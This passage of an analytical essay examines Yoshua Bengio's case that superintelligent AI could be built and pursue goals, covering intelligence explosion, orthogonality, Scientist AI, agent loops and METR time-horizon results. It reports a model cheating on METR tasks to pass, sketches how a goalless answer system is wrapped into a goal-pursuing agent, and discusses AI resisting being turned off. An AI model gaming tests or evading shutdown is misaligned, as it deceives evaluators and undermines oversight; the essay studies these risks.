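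This last reason is weaker than it looks, because it depends on the scale. Chess ratings are designed so that a player with a 400-point lead is about ten times as likely to win as to lose, ignoring draws. So a player whose rating rises by the same amount every year multiplies their odds of beating an opponent whose rating stays the same by a constant factor each year. Chalmers admits that his argument has the same weakness, since it could succeed on one measure of intelligence and fail on another.

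Thorstad is more convincing about the evidence for proportionality. Chalmers had argued that a small difference in ability allowed Alan Turing to invent the computer, when an average person would have invented nothing important. Thorstad answers that this is one example from the beginning of the field, when the easy ideas were still available. Chalmers also confuses intelligence with a talent for design, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer.

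### Can growth accelerate anyway?

Diminishing returns do not always slow growth down. Suppose each doubling of an AI system's research ability takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before. If people do the research at a steady pace, progress slows. But if the AI does it, each doubling also doubles the pace of research, so the next one takes 1.5/2, or three-quarters, of the time. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes nine months and the third less than seven. In general, if each doubling needs r times as much research as the last, the nth takes

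(r/2)^(n−1)

years. Progress accelerates if r is below 2 and slows if it is above 2. With r at 1.5, all the doublings together would take only four years, however many there were.

Economists use models with a similar structure to study growth. In a 2023 review of the arguments, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu explained how growth could accelerate despite steep diminishing returns if AI can replace people in most kinds of work and its earnings can pay for more AI workers. Researchers then become more numerous as well as more able, which can compensate for values of r above 2.

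Thorstad acknowledges that some defenders of an intelligence explosion already include diminishing returns in their models, but he argues that they have too little evidence for their other assumptions. This criticism is partly right, because nobody knows what r is for AI research or whether it would stay the same through dozens of doublings. Each doubling would also require chips and experiments, so the time it takes can't shrink towards zero. And an economy could grow tenfold by employing more machines of human ability, without any of them becoming more intelligent. The growth models therefore show that progress could accelerate even as problems get harder, but not that an intelligence explosion is likely.

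Thorstad's argument, if right, barely weakens Hypothesis 2. He writes that diminishing returns may not be a severe threat to research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". He adds that his argument is compatible with AI systems having more memory, faster learning and other cognitive advantages over people. He also grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may come close to human intelligence. But if he is right, there is no assurance that machines would move far ahead of people or do so quickly, and Bengio's worry that AI could "rapidly surpass" people would need other support.

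### Whether intelligence is a single scale

The technology writer Kevin Kelly has argued that it makes little sense to call a machine smarter than humans, because minds differ in many separate abilities and there is no single scale on which to rank them. A squirrel, for example, can remember where it buried thousands of nuts, and calculators have always been better than people at arithmetic.

However, one thing can be better than another even without a single scale for comparing them. There is no obvious way to weigh running against throwing the javelin, but an athlete who beats a rival in all ten events of the decathlon is the better decathlete under any sensible scoring system. Similarly, a machine that outdid people in every ability would be smarter than they are, whatever intelligence is. Kelly's objection is more serious for a machine that is better than people at most abilities but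 worse at some, because whether it is smarter then depends on how much each ability counts.

Chalmers restates his argument without mentioning intelligence. It requires an ability that helps to create more of itself, such as programming, since better programmers can write programs that are better at programming. Improving this ability must also improve others, such as scientific reasoning. He admits that this second condition might fail. People who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others, but we can't assume the same of machines. Bengio faces a similar difficulty, because fast copying helps only with the abilities that the original system has.

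### Whether extra intelligence would help

Other critics accept that machines could become more intelligent but doubt that they would gain much from it. Sotala discusses Monica Anderson and Neil Lawrence's argument that the world is too unpredictable. In weather forecasting, for example, if the error in a forecast doubles every two days, measurements twice as accurate extend the forecast by two days, and measurements a thousand times as accurate extend it by only 20.

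Sotala agrees that such limits exist but replies that humans may be far from them. In a large forecasting tournament, the best amateurs, known as superforecasters, predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the other participants predicted events 100 days away. They probably did not consider vastly more factors. According to research Sotala cites, people can usually simulate only about three causes at once in their heads, while computer models can include thousands of variables. The tournament result is good evidence that most people are far from the limits, but it does not show how far the superforecasters are from them.

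Sebastian Benthall, who studies information and society, argued in 2017 that a system can't become much better at prediction just by rewriting itself, because prediction also depends on data and hardware. This is an argument against the idea that an isolated program could become superintelligent by thinking alone, but it is weaker against Bengio's machine, which could have thousands of copies collecting data in different places.

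In the same year, the AI researcher François Chollet argued that most human intelligence lies in civilisation, in its books, tools and institutions, so a better brain alone would achieve little. But brains clearly matter too, since, as Bostrom notes, other animals do not reach human abilities even when people train them intensively. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, observes that the human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so large gains in ability do not always require far more hardware. Language models also learn from civilisation's books and can use many of its tools.

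A related objection is that many problems are intractable for any computer. The essayist Gwern Branwen replies that a system can outperform its rivals without solving such problems perfectly. Computers can beat every human chess player, even though they cannot calculate the best move in every position. Hypothesis 2 compares machines with people, who face the same limits.

### The uneven machines of 2026

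On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model. It is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Michael Rubinstein reports that all 175,187 files also passed his own checks.

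The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that OpenAI had released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in October. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate answers is NP-hard.

Mathematicians had tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years, so whatever produced the proof can do mathematics that people alone had not managed. But the proof was partly a human achievement. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a report that Alpöge, an expert, had guided Claude through months of repeated attempts. OpenAI obtained most of the 377 results it released in October from a single prompt each, so they are better evidence of what a machine can do by itself, although the Riemann hypothesis is far more famous. The first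 version of the Riemann proof also showed the advantages of being digital. Torres reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take a person reading 100 pages a day nearly seven years.

Results differ on tests of everyday professional work. The research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch judged the models by the standards it applies to its staff, to avoid the usual faults of benchmarks (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

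Epoch published results for newer models in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models tested met the staff standard on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, though the two have similar scores on Epoch's index of benchmarks. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans.

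*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) describes the same unevenness. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, asked Fable 5.2 to turn a tiny keyboard with a few light-up keys into a games console. It worked out how to control the device without public instructions and wrote six playable games on the first try. When he asked for a fun website based on a famously hard literature course taught by the poet W. H. Auden, the model produced an accurate but joyless site. It had not detected the problem itself, but fixed it within minutes once he complained.

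The difference probably comes largely from feedback. Sotala cites a comparison of professions in which mathematicians, chess masters and weather forecasters became experts, while stockbrokers and clinical psychologists did not, largely because they rarely found out clearly whether they had been right. He also predicted that programs combining trained intuition with automatic proof checking might become superhuman at mathematics. A proof checker clearly accepts or rejects each proof, so a developer can train a model on the results and a user can discard a thousand failures. No program can check as reliably whether an article has identified the most important finding.

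The November results do not refute Hypothesis 2, because it is about computers with human-level learning abilities, which today's models may lack. A new employee at Epoch gradually learns what the group considers good work, and a model that can't do the same lacks an ability that Bengio assumes. But the results do count against a careless version of the hypothesis, in which digital advantages supply missing abilities rather than only amplifying existing ones. Today's models already have enormous speed and memory, can run as many copies, and have read more than any person could, yet they did not do Epoch's work better than its staff.

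Whether a system counts as superintelligent also depends on what "across the board" means. It can't mean every task, since a competent adult can always force a draw at noughts and crosses. If it means nearly every kind of intellectual work, no model that Epoch tested is superintelligent, however good it is at mathematics. On this strict reading, a system becomes superintelligent only when its weakest important ability overtakes ours, by which time its strongest abilities might have been superhuman for years.

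In his FAQ, Bengio uses a looser standard, calling an AI superhuman if it outperforms people on "a vast array of tasks", and says that it need not surpass them on every task to be a major threat. The abilities he worries about include strategic reasoning, persuasion, developing new technologies and hacking. A machine that excelled at all of these but had poor taste in web design would fall short of superintelligence in the strict sense, but it could still be dangerous.

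## Whether a superintelligent system would have goals

Claim 1 requires goals as well as the abilities on Bengio's list. A machine could have all of those abilities and still do nothing until somebody asked it a question. Bengio infers from the success of reinforcement learning that a superintelligent system could have goals.

The inference is not valid as it stands, because two properties can each be possible without being possible together. For example, a flat map of the world can show the true shapes of small regions, as Mercator's does, or the true relative sizes of countries, as some others do, but mathematicians have proved that no flat map can do both. Bengio needs some reason to think that intelligence and goals can be combined.

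One reason to think a superintelligent system could have goals is that people have both intelligence and goals. The two are therefore compatible up to the human level, and it would be odd if they stopped being compatible just above it.

Another reason comes from how developers train models. Reinforcement learning is one of the ways they make models more capable, whereas Bengio writes as though they would add superintelligence to a system that already had goals. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) credits reinforcement learning with gains in coding and mathematics. So the same training can improve a system's abilities and teach it to choose actions for their results. The article adds that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new direction for research.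 If nobody solves this problem, developers might build systems that pursue goals very well in mathematics but badly in politics. Such systems would also fall short of superintelligence, so they would not be evidence that intelligence and goals conflict.

### The orthogonality thesis

A sufficiently intelligent system might still see that its goal was pointless and drop it. Philosophers discuss this possibility in connection with the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) states in *The Superintelligent Will* as the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A final goal is one that a system pursues for its own sake. The thesis is named after orthogonal axes on a graph, where a point's position on one axis doesn't determine its position on the other. Bostrom imagines an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand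 on Boracay, an island in the Philippines.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve goals. The thesis is hard to reject on that definition. A satnav that can find the fastest route to a hospital can also find the fastest route to a cliff edge. The words "more or less" allow for a few exceptions. For example, a very simple system could not hold a complicated goal in memory, and a system with an urgent goal of being stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

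The thesis gets some support from David Hume, who thought that beliefs cannot move people to act unless they also have some desire. Bostrom does not rely on Hume, because even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, a strong enough desire could outweigh them, or a highly intelligent system might never form them. He also distinguishes intelligence from rationality in a richer sense. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought it would be irrational for a man to care about pain in the usual way but be indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. Bostrom can agree and still call the man intelligent, since he might be brilliant at scheduling painful appointments for Tuesdays.

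Some writers draw conclusions that the orthogonality thesis doesn't support. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that people defend the modest claim that such minds are theoretically possible, then rely on a stronger one that exaggerates the chance of hostile AI. Bostrom himself says in a footnote that the thesis does not imply that giving a superintelligent agent a chosen goal would be easy in practice, even for people who know how to build the intelligent part.

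Claim 1 requires only that a superintelligent system could pursue at least one goal, whereas the thesis covers nearly all goals. However, Claim 1 also requires that engineers be able to produce a system with that goal, which the thesis does not establish. Bengio's answer is that they could use reinforcement learning. Claim 1 does not require the training to produce the goal the developers intended.

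### Müller and Cannon's objection

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the orthogonality thesis on Bostrom's definition of intelligence but deny that it helps to show that AI threatens human survival. They reconstruct the standard argument with two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. In their view, the first is true of general intelligence of the human kind, but more of it, while the second is true of instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. If "intelligence" changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion does not follow.

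Müller and Cannon compare the two kinds of intelligence to a foot soldier and a general. The soldier works out how to carry out an order. The general has to keep reconsidering what the problem is, and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. An ordinary chess program is like the soldier, and it is harmless because it considers only the board. To become dangerous, it would have to look beyond the game and realise, for instance, that it can't win if somebody turns it off. But they argue that a system that could do that could also ask whether winning is worth the harm. They object that people who worry about AI imagine a superintelligent Go program concluding that it should kill everyone to improve its chances, but never that "some things are more important than me winning at Go". They think it is arbitrary to assume the program could have the first thought but not the second.

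The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström answers Müller and Cannon in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He says that the Go program could consider every thought on their list without accepting it. A more intelligent system is less likely to accept that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false. If "better" means "leading to more wins at Go", the statement that keeping a promise is better than breaking it is also false when both lead to the same number of wins. If "better" means "causing less suffering", the program might accept the statement and carry on as before, because its goal has nothing to do with suffering.

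Häggström makes a similar point about changing goals. His example is an AI whose final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which considers switching to the goal of preserving ecosystems. It can compare the two goals only by the number of paperclips each would lead to. Switching would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps its goal. It might switch if a more powerful AI threatened to destroy every paperclip in reach unless it did, and offered it 10^17 paperclips for obeying, but it would then be switching for the sake of paperclips. Häggström concludes that it makes sense to regard all intelligence as instrumental, including the ability to reflect on goals. If so, both premises can use "intelligence" in the same sense.

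Häggström allows an exception, which he calls the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Objective moral truths would have to exist, any sufficiently intelligent system would have to be able to discover them, and knowing them would have to make it act on them. Philosophers dispute all three conditions. If they all held, the paperclip maker would probably abandon its goal. Häggström admits that his reply is a little circular here, because it assumes that a superintelligent system can have a stable goal like making paperclips, which the Tall Order would rule out. He also mentions an intermediate possibility, that reflection would lead systems with many different goals towards a few final ones.

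Häggström's argument is the stronger one. Müller and Cannon show that a generally intelligent system could reflect on its goals, but not that it would judge them by a standard people would like. But his paperclip maker may still be a poor model of real AI. Müller and Cannon point out that people often reflect on their goals when those goals conflict. A system trained on thousands of tasks may also have many conflicting tendencies and no single final goal, so its behaviour could change in ways that Häggström's argument does not cover.

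Claim 1 holds whichever side is right, because a machine that reflected on its goals and changed them would still have goals. It would fit Bengio's definition of an autonomous goal-directed entity better than the paperclip maker does, because it would choose its own goals. Müller and Cannon's objection concerns whether those goals would be harmful, and they grant that purely instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

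### Intelligence without goals

The engineer Eric Drexler challenges the goals in Claim 1 more directly in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, arguing that advanced AI need not be an agent at all. He thinks that people who imagine superintelligence as a single mind with its own plans are misled by the example of human beings. AI companies develop services, which are systems that perform a particular kind of task within limits on time and resources. A translation service, for example, takes a document, returns a translation and stops. Developing new services is itself a task that AI can increasingly do. Drexler's "comprehensive AI services" would together do everything a superintelligent agent could do, including improving AI, though none of them would have a long-term goal. He thinks such services could build agents, but that progress in AI does not depend on their doing so.

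A collection of limited services might still have goals as a whole. Each department of a company has a limited job, but the company can pursue profit for decades. Bengio compares corporations to AI systems for this reason, treating the people in them as "cogs in the machine". Whether Drexler's services behaved like a company would depend on how people connected them. If a person reviewed each result and decided what to request next, the goals would be that person's. If one service chose the tasks for all the others and checked their results against a lasting target, the whole collection would be goal-directed.

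In 2023 Bengio proposed an AI modelled on an idealised scientist, which would try to understand the world but not to change it. He and his colleagues developed the idea in a 2025 paper, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, under the name "Scientist AI". One part of the system proposes theories that could explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions. Both keep track of uncertainty, so the answers are probabilities. If two theories fit the data equally well and only one of them implies that a drug is toxic, the system should report a substantial chance of toxicity instead of relying on one theory.

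A language model learns to continue a text as its author might have, so it can pick up the author's aims along with the facts. A Scientist AI would instead treat the text as an observation to explain. Given an advertisement claiming that a cream removes wrinkles, it would consider both the theory that the cream works and the theory that the company wants to sell it. Bengio and his colleagues suggest using such a system to help with research and as a guardrail for AI agents. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and other software would block the action if the probability was too high.

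Even a system that only makes predictions might not be entirely free of goals. A forecast that a bank will collapse can cause a run on the bank and so come true. If developers rewarded a system whenever its published forecasts were accurate, it could learn to make forecasts that cause the events they predict. Developers can reduce this danger by training the system on events that its answers could not have affected, but they have to think to do this.

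### From answers to actions

People who doubt that AI will remain a set of tools usually reply that agents are more useful. Gwern Branwen made this case in 2016 in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A trading program that had to wait for a person to approve every trade would lose money to one that did not. Agents may also learn more, because a system that chooses its own experiments can look for the data it most needs. Bengio largely agrees. He expects more autonomous systems to learn faster because they can act to get relevant information, and thinks companies and armies may find that autonomy makes their systems stronger.

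Adding goals may also be easy. Suppose someone has a superintelligent system that only answers questions, and writes a short program around it:

1. Ask the system which available action is most likely to lead to goal G, given everything that has happened so far.
2. Carry out that action.
3. Record the result and return to the first step.

The question-answering system might have no goals, but the program and the system together pursue G as well as the system can plan. A Scientist AI that gave only probabilities could be used the same way. The program could list some actions, get the probability of G after each one, and choose the action that makes G most likely.

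This loop repairs Bengio's inference by showing how a single system could be both goal-directed and superintelligent. Reinforcement learning shows only that goal-directed systems are possible, and his hypotheses are meant to show only that superintelligent systems are possible. The loop depends on the answers being good and quick enough to act on. Bengio's example, Auto-GPT, worked in a similar way but often got stuck because its language model planned badly. A system smarter than humans across the board would not have that weakness.

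The builders of a question-answering system could make the loop harder to write by training the system to refuse certain questions, or by keeping it on guarded computers and limiting what outsiders can ask. These precautions are sensible, but other builders could leave them out.

Drexler and Bengio give reasons to believe that people can build superintelligence without goals. This is compatible with Claim 1, which requires only that somebody could add goals, and the loop is good evidence that somebody could. It is a different claim that nobody will add them. If that were true, Claim 1 would be much less worrying but not false, because it is about what people could build. Whether competition would push people to add goals is a separate question.

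### What AI agents could do in 2026

Developers have been adding goals to language models since 2023. The best-known measurements of the results come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR turns a model into an agent with a "scaffold", software that gives the model tools and lets it act, see what happened and act again. It then gives the agent a task, such as finding a fault in a program, and leaves it to work without help.

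METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it scores the results. METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average to do most of the tasks, and it uses the time they took as a measure of difficulty. Each agent gets six attempts at every task. METR then fits a curve to the results, which has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the time the task takes a human expert and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The number h is the agent's 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task at which it should succeed half the time. With a horizon of 12 hours and a β of 1, an agent would have an 80 per cent chance of completing a 3-hour task and a 20 per cent chance of completing a 48-hour one.

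The horizon is based on how long tasks take a person, not how long an agent can work by itself. Agents usually finish a task several times faster. An even chance of success overall doesn't mean an even chance on each task. GPT-5, a 2025 model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks near that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

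Horizons have grown quickly. Ajeya Cotra of METR reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, up from about 5 hours for a model released two and a half months earlier. The 95 per cent confidence interval was wide (5.3 to 66 hours) because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. Only 31 of its 228 tasks took people 8 hours or more (METR, 2026).

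In November, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish is doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow tenfold in a year.

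The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Equal steps on METR's scale can also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

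Agents do worse on ordinary work, where instructions are vaguer and success is harder to check. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's own agents, working without human help, complete 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours but fail at 75 per cent of one kind of complex coding task. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam compared such company data with estimates based on METR's chart. For tasks at which agents succeed 80 per cent of the time, the estimated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The exact ratios are uncertain because the comparison relies on converting scores from another index into time horizons. But the gap is still large enough to matter, and METR warns that its tasks are much "cleaner" than most paid work.

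### Whether these agents have goals in Bengio's sense

A long time horizon doesn't by itself show that a system is goal-directed. A pocket calculator can do sums in a second that would take a person all day, but it has no goals. The way agents complete METR's longer tasks is better evidence. METR describes a typical one as debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals a new problem. Nobody can list the steps in advance, so the agent has to choose each subgoal based on what it has just found.

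Another sign of goal-directedness is finding a different route to the same result when the obvious one is blocked. In June 2026, METR could not settle on a time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on some tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that the horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. A model that gets a passing result by a route the testers did not intend behaves as though its goal were to pass rather than to do the work. But it might only be repeating tricks that training had rewarded, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

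Bengio's definition counts subgoals of human-provided goals, so the agents METR tests already meet it while working on a task. They would not meet a stricter definition that required them to choose their own final goals. Bengio reserves "fully autonomous" for something whose main goal is to survive and reproduce, and METR's results give no evidence that these agents have such a goal. In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI (2026) says that its agents can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but that people still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

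Agents may not yet be good enough to take over those decisions. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. A superintelligent system would have to be better than people at this kind of judgement too. But it could satisfy Claim 1 without choosing its own final goal, since it could take one from a person and work out everything else for itself.

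## What the principles are and whether they are known

Bengio's Claim 3 depends on knowing "the required principles", but he does not say what they are. His post first discusses the principles that make human intelligence possible, then those needed to build superintelligence, and finally a "recipe". People could know one of these without knowing the others.

The principles of superintelligence could be a scientific theory of intelligence, an engineering recipe that works, or a search that finds a solution nobody understands. The history of bread includes examples of all three. Bakers followed working recipes for thousands of years before Louis Pasteur showed in the 1850s that living yeast causes fermentation, which explains why dough rises. Their wheat came from farmers who kept seed from the best plants each year without knowing about genes.

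### Evolution, emulation, flight and neural networks

Evolution produced human brains by search alone and, as Chalmers notes, needed no intelligence or forethought. So intelligent systems can arise without anyone knowing the principles in any sense. This is compatible with Claim 3, in which Bengio says only that knowing the principles would be enough.

The AI researcher Igor Aleksander objected to Chalmers that designing a machine more intelligent than people requires complete self-knowledge and a complete psychology of human thought. Chalmers replied that engineers could copy a brain by brute force "without much theoretical understanding". This method, called brain emulation, would still require enough science to know which physical details to copy.

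The Wright brothers had a working method for building an aeroplane but only part of the theory behind it. Their early gliders produced less lift than they had calculated from published figures, so in 1901 they tested around 200 small wings in a home-made wind tunnel. They learned which shapes worked but could not calculate why. They made their first powered flight in 1903, but Ludwig Prandtl did not publish his mathematical theory of the lift of real wings until 1918, after air forces had already used aeroplanes in the First World War.

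Developers write the procedure that trains today's neural networks, and they understand its steps. The procedure searches for a network that performs well by adjusting billions of numbers, but nobody can fully explain how the finished network works. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Dwarkesh Patel in the interview *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025) that even pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, is very hard to reason about. When a model makes a mistake, for example, it is difficult to tell whether the training data covered that case badly.

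### Claim 3 under each meaning

If the principles are a theory, Claim 3 could easily be false. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, describes "Universal AI", the theoretical endpoint of machine intelligence, as well understood. In the standard version of the theory, an ideal agent considers every computer program that could have produced its observations so far. It gives a program of l bits a weight of 2^(−l), so a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one. The agent uses the weighted programs to predict the results of its possible actions and takes the one with the highest expected reward. No computer can do this exactly, because it would have to know which programs eventually stop running. Researchers therefore have a theory of ideal intelligence that does not explain how to build it.

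Knowing a search process may not be enough to build superintelligent AI either. Biologists understand natural selection well, but by Shulman and Bostrom's estimates nobody has the computing power to rerun it.

If the principles are a recipe, Claim 3 is close to true by definition, since having a recipe for something means knowing how to make it. But the only sure way to find out whether a new recipe works is to follow it. The Wrights could not be certain of their design until it flew. Similarly, a company might learn that it had a recipe for superintelligence only by training a superintelligent system. People would then have no time to decide whether to go ahead between learning the principles and building the system.

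Claim 3 has the most content if the principles are a theory, and Bengio once proposed a more practical kind of theory than Universal AI. In *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, Goyal and Bengio (2020) suggest that human and animal intelligence might be explained by a few principles rather than a long list of rules of thumb. They compare these principles to the laws of physics, which are few but take a lot of computation to apply to complicated systems. The principles they have in mind are mostly inductive biases, such as the assumption that most things depend directly on only a few others. When a lamp goes out, a learner that assumes this will check the bulb and the fuse and ignore the furniture.

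On this reading, Claim 3 is a bold prediction that once researchers have a short list of ideas, the rest will be engineering. It would be false if intelligence depended on thousands of unrelated tricks. Even with a short list, the engineering might be hard. Goyal and Bengio acknowledge that it is sometimes not obvious how to turn an inductive bias into a working method, and that doing so is often the main contribution of a research paper.

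Bengio's warning does not depend on this bolder claim. A recipe without a theory would be just as dangerous, and perhaps more so, because its users would understand less about what they were making. How soon the danger could arrive depends on how close anyone is to having such a recipe.

### From 2010 to 2024

In 2010 Chalmers thought the biggest obstacle to AI was finding the right algorithms, and that "no-one has come close to finding them yet". Two years later, researchers trained the ImageNet network on just two graphics chips, and similar networks soon dominated the field. According to 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, this approach combined insights from the 1970s and 1980s with huge amounts of data and computing power. If today's methods turn out to be enough, Chalmers was partly mistaken, because researchers in 2010 already had some of the central ideas but did not know what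 they could do.

In 2020, Goyal and Bengio did not think researchers had already found the main principles and only had to scale up. Networks performed much worse in conditions unlike those of their training, and Goyal and Bengio argued that more data and computing power would not close this gap without additional inductive biases.

Four years later, Bengio (2024) wrote in *National and International Security in an AGI Context* that experts had long considered the lack of internal deliberation one of AI's main weaknesses. Because a new kind of model deliberates before it answers, he thought developers might be "on the brink of bridging the gap to human-level reasoning".

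Scale can sometimes make up for a missing idea. Goyal and Bengio describe inductive biases as "training data in disguise", because a learner with weaker assumptions can often get the same result from more examples. In the loan example, the right assumption cut the number of examples needed from 1,024 to five. So whether known methods are enough depends partly on how much data can be collected. Goyal and Bengio suspect that doing without some biases would take exponentially more data, and nobody could collect that much.

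### The case that known methods are enough

Familiar ways to improve a language model include training a larger one on more text, using more reinforcement learning, letting it think longer about each question, and building better agent scaffolds. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in a January 2025 blog post, *Reflections*, that his company was confident it knew how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of people's intellectual work. He was also raising very large sums to build it, so he had a reason to sound confident.

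The forecasters behind the AI Futures Model measure the remaining distance largely in computing power. They use METR's time horizons to estimate how much would be needed for an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) reports that their expected dates had become slightly earlier. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* (2026) records that two of the group's researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, moved their AGI forecasts later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026.

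The model measures "effective" computing power, which also includes gains from more efficient algorithms, so it can account for new ideas that come as many small improvements. Genewein and colleagues report that most past efficiency gains came that way. But the extrapolation would be misleading if the next stage required one large idea that nobody has had.

MIRI, a non-profit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if researchers build it this decade, also thinks it may be near. In *The Problem* (2024, revised December 2025), MIRI's researchers decline to rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and say they would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. They warn about what would happen if researchers built superintelligence with "anything like the field's current technical understanding or methods", which would mean having a recipe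 without a good theory. They don't claim that today's methods are definitely enough to build it.

Sceptics have also underestimated these methods before. In 2022 LeCun argued that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn this. According to 80,000 Hours, GPT-3.5 could answer a question about this with some consistency within months, and GPT-4 answered it easily. LeCun was probably right that few people write such things down, but he was wrong to infer that a model could not work them out from what people do write.

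### The case that basic ideas are missing

LeCun still considers large language models a dead end and has left Meta to develop "world models" at his own company, AMI Labs, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). A world model learns how the physical world behaves so that it can predict the results of possible actions.

He supports his view with a calculation, which the Chinese technology press covered in IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026). Developers train a large language model on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, which are pieces of text about the size of a word. At three bytes each, that is 60 to 90 terabytes, which LeCun rounds up to 100. It is nearly all the public text on the internet, and a person would need thousands of years to read it. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes per second. The total is

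16,000 × 3,600 × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes.

So a small child has already taken in as much data by sight as the largest models take in from text. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

The calculation is a poor argument for that conclusion. By this measure, a child staring at a blank wall takes in 2 megabytes every second but learns almost nothing. Children born blind receive none of the 115 terabytes, and they still develop human intelligence. The conclusion also applies only to training on text, and developers already train models on images and by reinforcement learning.

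LeCun's point about driving is better. In October 2026 he told an audience in Seoul that any teenager can learn to drive with a few hours' practice, but nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere and in all conditions (IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026)). Sutskever partly answers this. He told Patel that evolution may have given people a lot of help with vision and movement, and that at five he could probably already recognise cars well enough to drive. On this view, a teenager learning to drive relies on abilities that took hundreds of millions of years to evolve.

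But Sutskever also thinks something basic is missing. People learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably too, and evolution can't have prepared them for either. He infers that people are simply better learners, and says that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compares a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique with one who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. He says today's models are like the first student, but with even more practice.

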